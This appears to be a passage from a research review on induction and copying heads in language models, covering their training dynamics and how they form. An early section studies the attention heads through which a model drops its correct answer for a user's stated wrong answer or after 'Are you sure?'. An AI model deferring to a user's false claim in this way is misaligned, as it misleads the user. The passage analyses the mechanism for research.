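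These opinion heads had low scores for both prefix matching and copying, so they aren't typical induction heads. They also worked when the opinion shared no content words with the answer. For example, the user described the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before.

This is strong evidence against the idea that override always starts with token copying. It is weaker evidence that the wrong answer comes from memory, because "Hydrogen" and its letter were still among the options in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found mostly the same heads with open questions that had no options, but in those prompts the user stated the wrong answer directly. An open question combined with a description would be a better test, since the model would have to produce a word that the prompt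 doesn't contain.

A low induction score doesn't rule out concept copying either, because the prefix-matching test isn't designed to detect it. Some opinion heads might copy the meaning of a whole description, as concept heads copy the meaning of a word.

The later heads, by contrast, carried the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did. The heads that mattered most in the opinion prompts also tended to matter most in the exchanged-letter prompts. This supports the idea that the same heads can serve both sources, but suggests that they serve one at a time. On this account, earlier heads pass on what the user believes and the later heads then retrieve a different answer, so the conflict is partly resolved before any head's contribution reaches the logits.

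Some pressure from a user works differently. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Some of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer. GPT-2's suppressing heads act similarly on a copied word, but there the suppression protects the true answer.

### Removing token heads and concept heads separately

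Most of these studies select heads by their effect on one kind of conflict, so they can't show which copying route an override uses. Feucht and colleagues rank token heads and concept heads by separate tests that involve no conflict. Removing each set, and then both together, while measuring override would connect the dual-route model to this dispute. The most informative prompts would be ones where the two routes can't do the same work:

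| Prompt | Heads the override should depend on |
|---|---|
| False answer is a made-up name ("The capital of Poland is Blavorsk") | token heads |
| False answer is a real city whose name has several tokens | either set, so removing both should be necessary |
| Prompt names Liechtenstein, and the false answer is "German" | concept heads if they carry the meaning, neither set if other parts of the model retrieve the answer |

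If overrides of the last kind still occurred after both sets were removed, that would support recall through the weights or some other kind of head, such as the opinion heads. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would be a control.

The main difficulty is that concept heads may also be necessary for recall, because concept heads and recall both rely on the end of the country's name. Removing these heads could lower the logit for "Warsaw" as much as the logit for "London" and leave the override rate unchanged, even if the heads had been copying the false answer. The experiment would therefore have to record the two logits separately and test the same facts without a false statement. It would also have to leave the strongest function vector heads in place, since removing them could stop the model from processing the prompt as a question, which may itself change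 the answer.

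## How the copying heads form during training

A finished model's weights show which pairs it has stored, but not how it learned them. The associative-memory account divides the copying circuit into separate matrices and describes what each training step adds to them, so it should predict which part a model learns first. It might also explain why models abruptly got better at using context in Olsson and colleagues' experiments. The dual-route model raises the separate question of whether concept heads start out as token heads.

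### Which matrix learns first

Bietti and colleagues followed the matrices of their simplified two-layer model throughout training. For the three matrices of the copying circuit, they used a recall probe, which measures the share of cues $u_i$ for which a matrix $W$ gives the intended partner $v_j$ the highest score:

$$R(W)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_{j'}\, v_{j'}^\top W u_i=j\Big]$$

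Here $M$ lists the pairs the matrix should hold. If the matrix should hold 65 pairs and ranks the right partner first for 52 of them, its recall is 80%. The measure for the feed-forward matrix was how far its predictions were from the true bigram probabilities.

When all the matrices were trained together, the feed-forward matrix learned the ordinary bigrams early. Recall also rose quickly in the output matrix $W_O^{(2)}$, which raises the logit of the copied character, but the model became only slightly better at predicting what follows a trigger. Most of that improvement came later, as $W_K^{(2)}$ and $W_K^{(1)}$ learned where the two heads should attend.

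To test whether this order was necessary, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer, trained the model only on the tokens that follow triggers, and froze some matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 steps. With the output matrix frozen, the two key matrices learned nothing. With the key matrices frozen, the output matrix still learned the right pairs, although the predictions stayed poor. $W_K^{(2)}$ also learned more easily with $W_K^{(1)}$ frozen than $W_K^{(1)}$ did with $W_K^{(2)}$ frozen.

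### Why copying comes before matching

At the start of training, the second head attends about equally to every position, so its output is an average of the whole text. This average still contains some information about the next character. Suppose all 65 characters are equally common, and a trigger has occurred once among the 64 characters so far. The trigger's successor must also be among them, so it makes up about 3% of them on average, compared with 1.5% for any other character. Over many texts, this small difference is enough for the output matrix to learn to raise the logit of each character in the average.

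The key matrices can't learn first, because attention affects the prediction only through what the head then outputs. For each position $s$ and possible next token $k$, the gradient for $W_K^{(2)}$ contains the factor

$$o_k^\top\, W_O^{(2)}W_V^{(2)}\,x_s$$

This factor is how much attending to position $s$ would raise the logit of $k$. It is noise while $W_O^{(2)}$ is random, but once $W_O^{(2)}$ copies, it is large wherever the token at $s$ is $k$, so training strengthens attention to positions that hold the correct token.

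Training can begin to improve $W_K^{(2)}$ before the previous-token head works properly. An untrained first head averages over all tokens so far, so a trigger has more weight in the tag of the token right after it than in later tags. If the trigger is at position 9, its weight is 1/10 in the tag at position 10 and 1/40 in the tag at position 40. Sharper tags help only once the second layer uses them, so $W_K^{(1)}$ is learned last.

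Bietti and colleagues proved a version of this argument for an idealised setting, in which one gradient step on each of the three matrices, in the order above, produces the copying circuit. They assumed one trigger per text, equally common characters, nearly orthogonal vectors and unlimited data. They also computed the loss only on the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence, simplified the attention layers and omitted the feed-forward layer.

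After the first step, the model still predicts almost at random. The second step often changes this little, because the head then attends to every position from the first trigger onwards. The circuit can therefore be mostly in place before the loss improves much, which would help explain an abrupt change like the one Olsson and colleagues saw.

However, the theorem assumes a preset order for training the matrices. It shows that this order works, but not that ordinary training, which changes all the matrices at once, would follow it.

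### Training all the parts at once

Muşat and colleagues derived the order without imposing it. In their task, the prompt lists $N$ item-label pairs and then repeats one item, and the model has to give that item's label. They proved that 19 numbers completely describe the weights of their simplified two-layer transformer throughout training, however large the model is. Only three of these numbers became large in practice, and they have the same roles as the strengths in Wang and Sato's formula: $\tau_3$ for copying to the output, $\tau_2$ for matching in the second layer and $\tau_1$ for attention to the preceding token.

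They then analyzed a model in which only these three numbers can change. All three start at zero and always pass 1/2 in the order $\tau_3$, $\tau_2$, $\tau_1$. The time to reach 1/2 grows in proportion to $N$ for $\tau_3$ and to $N^2$ for the other two. The right label makes up only about $1/N$ of the average that the untrained second head outputs, so the signal for $\tau_3$ is proportional to $1/N$. The signal for $\tau_2$ also depends on the blurred tags from the first layer, which adds another factor of $1/N$. For large $N$, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the total time.

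This is the best theoretical support for the memory account's order, because nothing in the training procedure favours one matrix over another. The proof still assumes unlimited data and orthogonal vectors, and the question is always about the last pair. But when Muşat and colleagues let all 19 numbers change, the three important ones developed in much the same way. The task involves no stored knowledge, so it can't test whether bigrams are learned before copying.

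### Late positions and the previous-token head

The memory account also predicts which pairs a model will fail to learn. Because $W_K^{(1)}$ in Bietti and colleagues' model stores a separate pair for each position, some pairs can end up weaker than others. After the third step of the theorem, the strength of the pair for position $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)$$

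where $P(t_q=t-1)$ is the probability that the trigger first occurs at position $t-1$. Even if this probability were the same everywhere, the pair for position 200 would be only about a tenth as strong as the pair for position 20. In the Shakespeare-based texts, triggers also tend to occur early, which weakens the late pairs further.

Wang and Sato compared this absolute encoding with their relative one, in which every text strengthens the same "one token back" association. They trained both kinds of model on 256-token sequences. The relative model learned over 90% of the associations its previous-token head needed, while the absolute model failed to learn most of those beyond position 128.

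The failure affects predictions less than one might expect from these figures, because the head needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger and there is usually one in the first half of the text. Wang and Sato's worst case is a trigger that first appears after position 128. Their relative encoding links "one token back" to the embedding of each token seen in training, so it fails on unfamiliar tokens, where the absolute encoding still works.

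Standard tests for induction heads could miss a failure at late positions. A common version repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens once, so it covers only the first 100 positions.

### What the training text has to contain

By changing the triggers, Bietti and colleagues could slow down different parts of the circuit:

| Change to the training texts | Effect on copying | Likely source of the delay |
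|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers per text | slower to develop | output matrix |
| Less common fixed triggers | slower to develop | output matrix |
| Random triggers instead of fixed ones | slower to develop | key matrices |

The first two changes leave fewer successors for the output matrix to learn from. Random triggers increase the number of pairs that $W_K^{(2)}$ has to store. (The "rare" triggers were still fairly common, since they were the sixth to tenth most frequent characters.)

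A model trained on random successors also copied ordinary ones well, but one trained on successors drawn from the usual bigram statistics was worse at copying unusual ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer already predicts ordinary successors, which leaves little error for the copying circuit to learn from. Stored knowledge can therefore affect how well a model learns to copy, and can also compete with copying later.

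Triggers in these texts are perfectly reliable, unlike repetition in natural text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied reliability separately. They trained 60 small models on texts generated from the bigram statistics of web pages. Frequency was the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which B had followed. Reliability was how often B then followed A again. A head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.5 developed roughly when reliability exceeded

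$$0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats of an earlier token A, the token B that followed A before has to follow it again about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, B has to follow again 89% of the time. When B followed again only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however frequent the repeats were.

This mostly supports the memory account. If token B rarely follows token A again, attending to B rarely reduces the loss. Splitting words into tokens probably helps the copying heads form, because a name such as "Dursleys" then repeats the same pairs of tokens each time it appears.

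Another of Aoyama and colleagues' results appears to contradict the theory. They trained models on generated text in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the added repetition. Even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, no head got a high prefix-matching score. Yet Bietti and colleagues proved that the circuit forms on almost exactly this kind of text, with random characters and one repeated pair. The loss in their theorem ignores unpredictable tokens, but with so much repetition most of the repeated part is predictable anyway. Some of Aoyama and colleagues' models showed partial copying by other measures, so they may have learned to copy in a way that the prefix-matching score misses.

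### When induction heads appear in language models

Aoyama and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models on ordinary web text with different context lengths $C$ and batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per training step). The number of steps before induction heads began to form was close to

$$U=\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. It also fitted existing Pythia models, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

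The formula seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' theorem on the effect of context length. Doubling the context reduces the number of steps by 35% under the formula, but under the theorem the heads take four times as long to form. The theorem assumes unlimited data at every step, so a longer context can only add distractors. In real training, a longer context also provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues note that Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found a delay with longer contexts in an artificial recall task. The theorem may therefore describe a real effect that other effects outweigh in ordinary text. Even in ordinary text, doubling the context increases the number of *tokens* needed by 30%.

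These experiments don't test the order in which a head's matrices develop. Aoyama and colleagues measured each head's attention to the right position and its contribution to the right logit, and both rose at about the same time. But the contribution to the logit stays low until the head attends to the right position, even if its output matrix already copies perfectly. A better test would use Elhage and colleagues' method of measuring copying directly from each head's value and output matrices, and apply it at every checkpoint.

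### Tracing the heads to training examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training texts that produce induction heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example had slightly more weight. They calculated each example's influence on individual heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models to check the estimates.

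Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. Many of the most influential examples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or code, and one was just "Aczg" repeated. This fits both Aoyama and colleagues' results and the memory account, since the circuit needs repeated pairs to form.

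The influential training examples were spread evenly over the period that Chen and colleagues studied, even though the heads formed abruptly within it. Examples from before, during or after the steepest part of the rise in induction scores worked about equally well as replacements at steps 1,400 to 1,500. Scores still rose when the researchers masked 95% of the training examples. The abrupt change therefore doesn't seem to come from a sudden change in the data, which supports an explanation in which ordinary text steadily strengthens several parts of the model that work well only together.

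Chen and colleagues also found that the drop in loss between early and late tokens changed along with the induction heads. They take this as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but the drop in loss mostly reflects copying. Their method assigns influence to whole heads, so it can't show whether the output matrix was learned before the key matrices. Calculating influence separately for each matrix might show this.

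### Copying before suppression

A language model can learn to copy before it learns when not to. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied prompts like the earlier example about Mary, John and a drink, where John's name appears twice, Mary's once, and the right continuation is "Mary". At training step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 32% of such prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving during this dip. Nine other training runs of this model size had a similar dip, and so did the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

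Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the mistake to a set of copying heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages made the models favour the repeated name less. Changing which name the heads read at its first mention shifted their output towards the new name. At this stage, the head that would later suppress "John" in Pythia-160M gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 85% a thousand steps later. Copying this head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy from 32% to 69%, so the head's late development explains much of the dip.

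The memory account may explain the early preference. A head that already copies but still attends evenly to the whole text will promote each token according to how often it has appeared, and "John" appears twice. The small models in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* went through a similar stage. They first predicted from token counts in the text, and later learned to use which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Whether this explains the dip in Pythia depends on where its copying heads attend at that point.

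The account can't explain the recovery, because its circuit contains no suppressing heads. It could perhaps be extended, since suppression may become useful only once copying causes mistakes, just as matching reduces the loss only once the output matrix copies. Dahiya and Blondin consider this possibility, but also suggest that the order may come from the training data.

### Do concept heads grow out of token heads?

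Token heads can start learning early because individual tokens are in the residual stream from the beginning of training. A head can't copy a whole word's meaning until earlier layers have learned to assemble it at the word's last token, so it might learn to copy tokens first and switch to meanings once they become available.

Feucht and colleagues looked for this change in checkpoints of the two models in their study with public training histories. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, perhaps because its heads had not finished specialising when training ended.

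The OLMo result shows that some concept heads began as token heads, but not that starting as a token head makes a head more likely to become a concept head. Feucht and colleagues chose the heads by their scores in the finished model and then looked back at earlier stages of training. To test whether the starting point matters, they would also need to know how many early token heads never became concept heads and how many concept heads began with low token scores.

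The change resembles the one that Yin and Steinhardt saw in Pythia, where some induction heads became function vector heads. The two changes may partly be the same, since one head can be both a concept head and a function vector head, as the top concept head is in both Llama models. But strong token copying doesn't seem to be a necessary first stage, because concept heads also formed in Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX model, where token copying was much weaker than usual. A more direct test would be to reset the strongest token heads partway through OLMo's training. If concept heads then appeared just as quickly elsewhere in the model, token copying would be a common but unimportant starting point for them.
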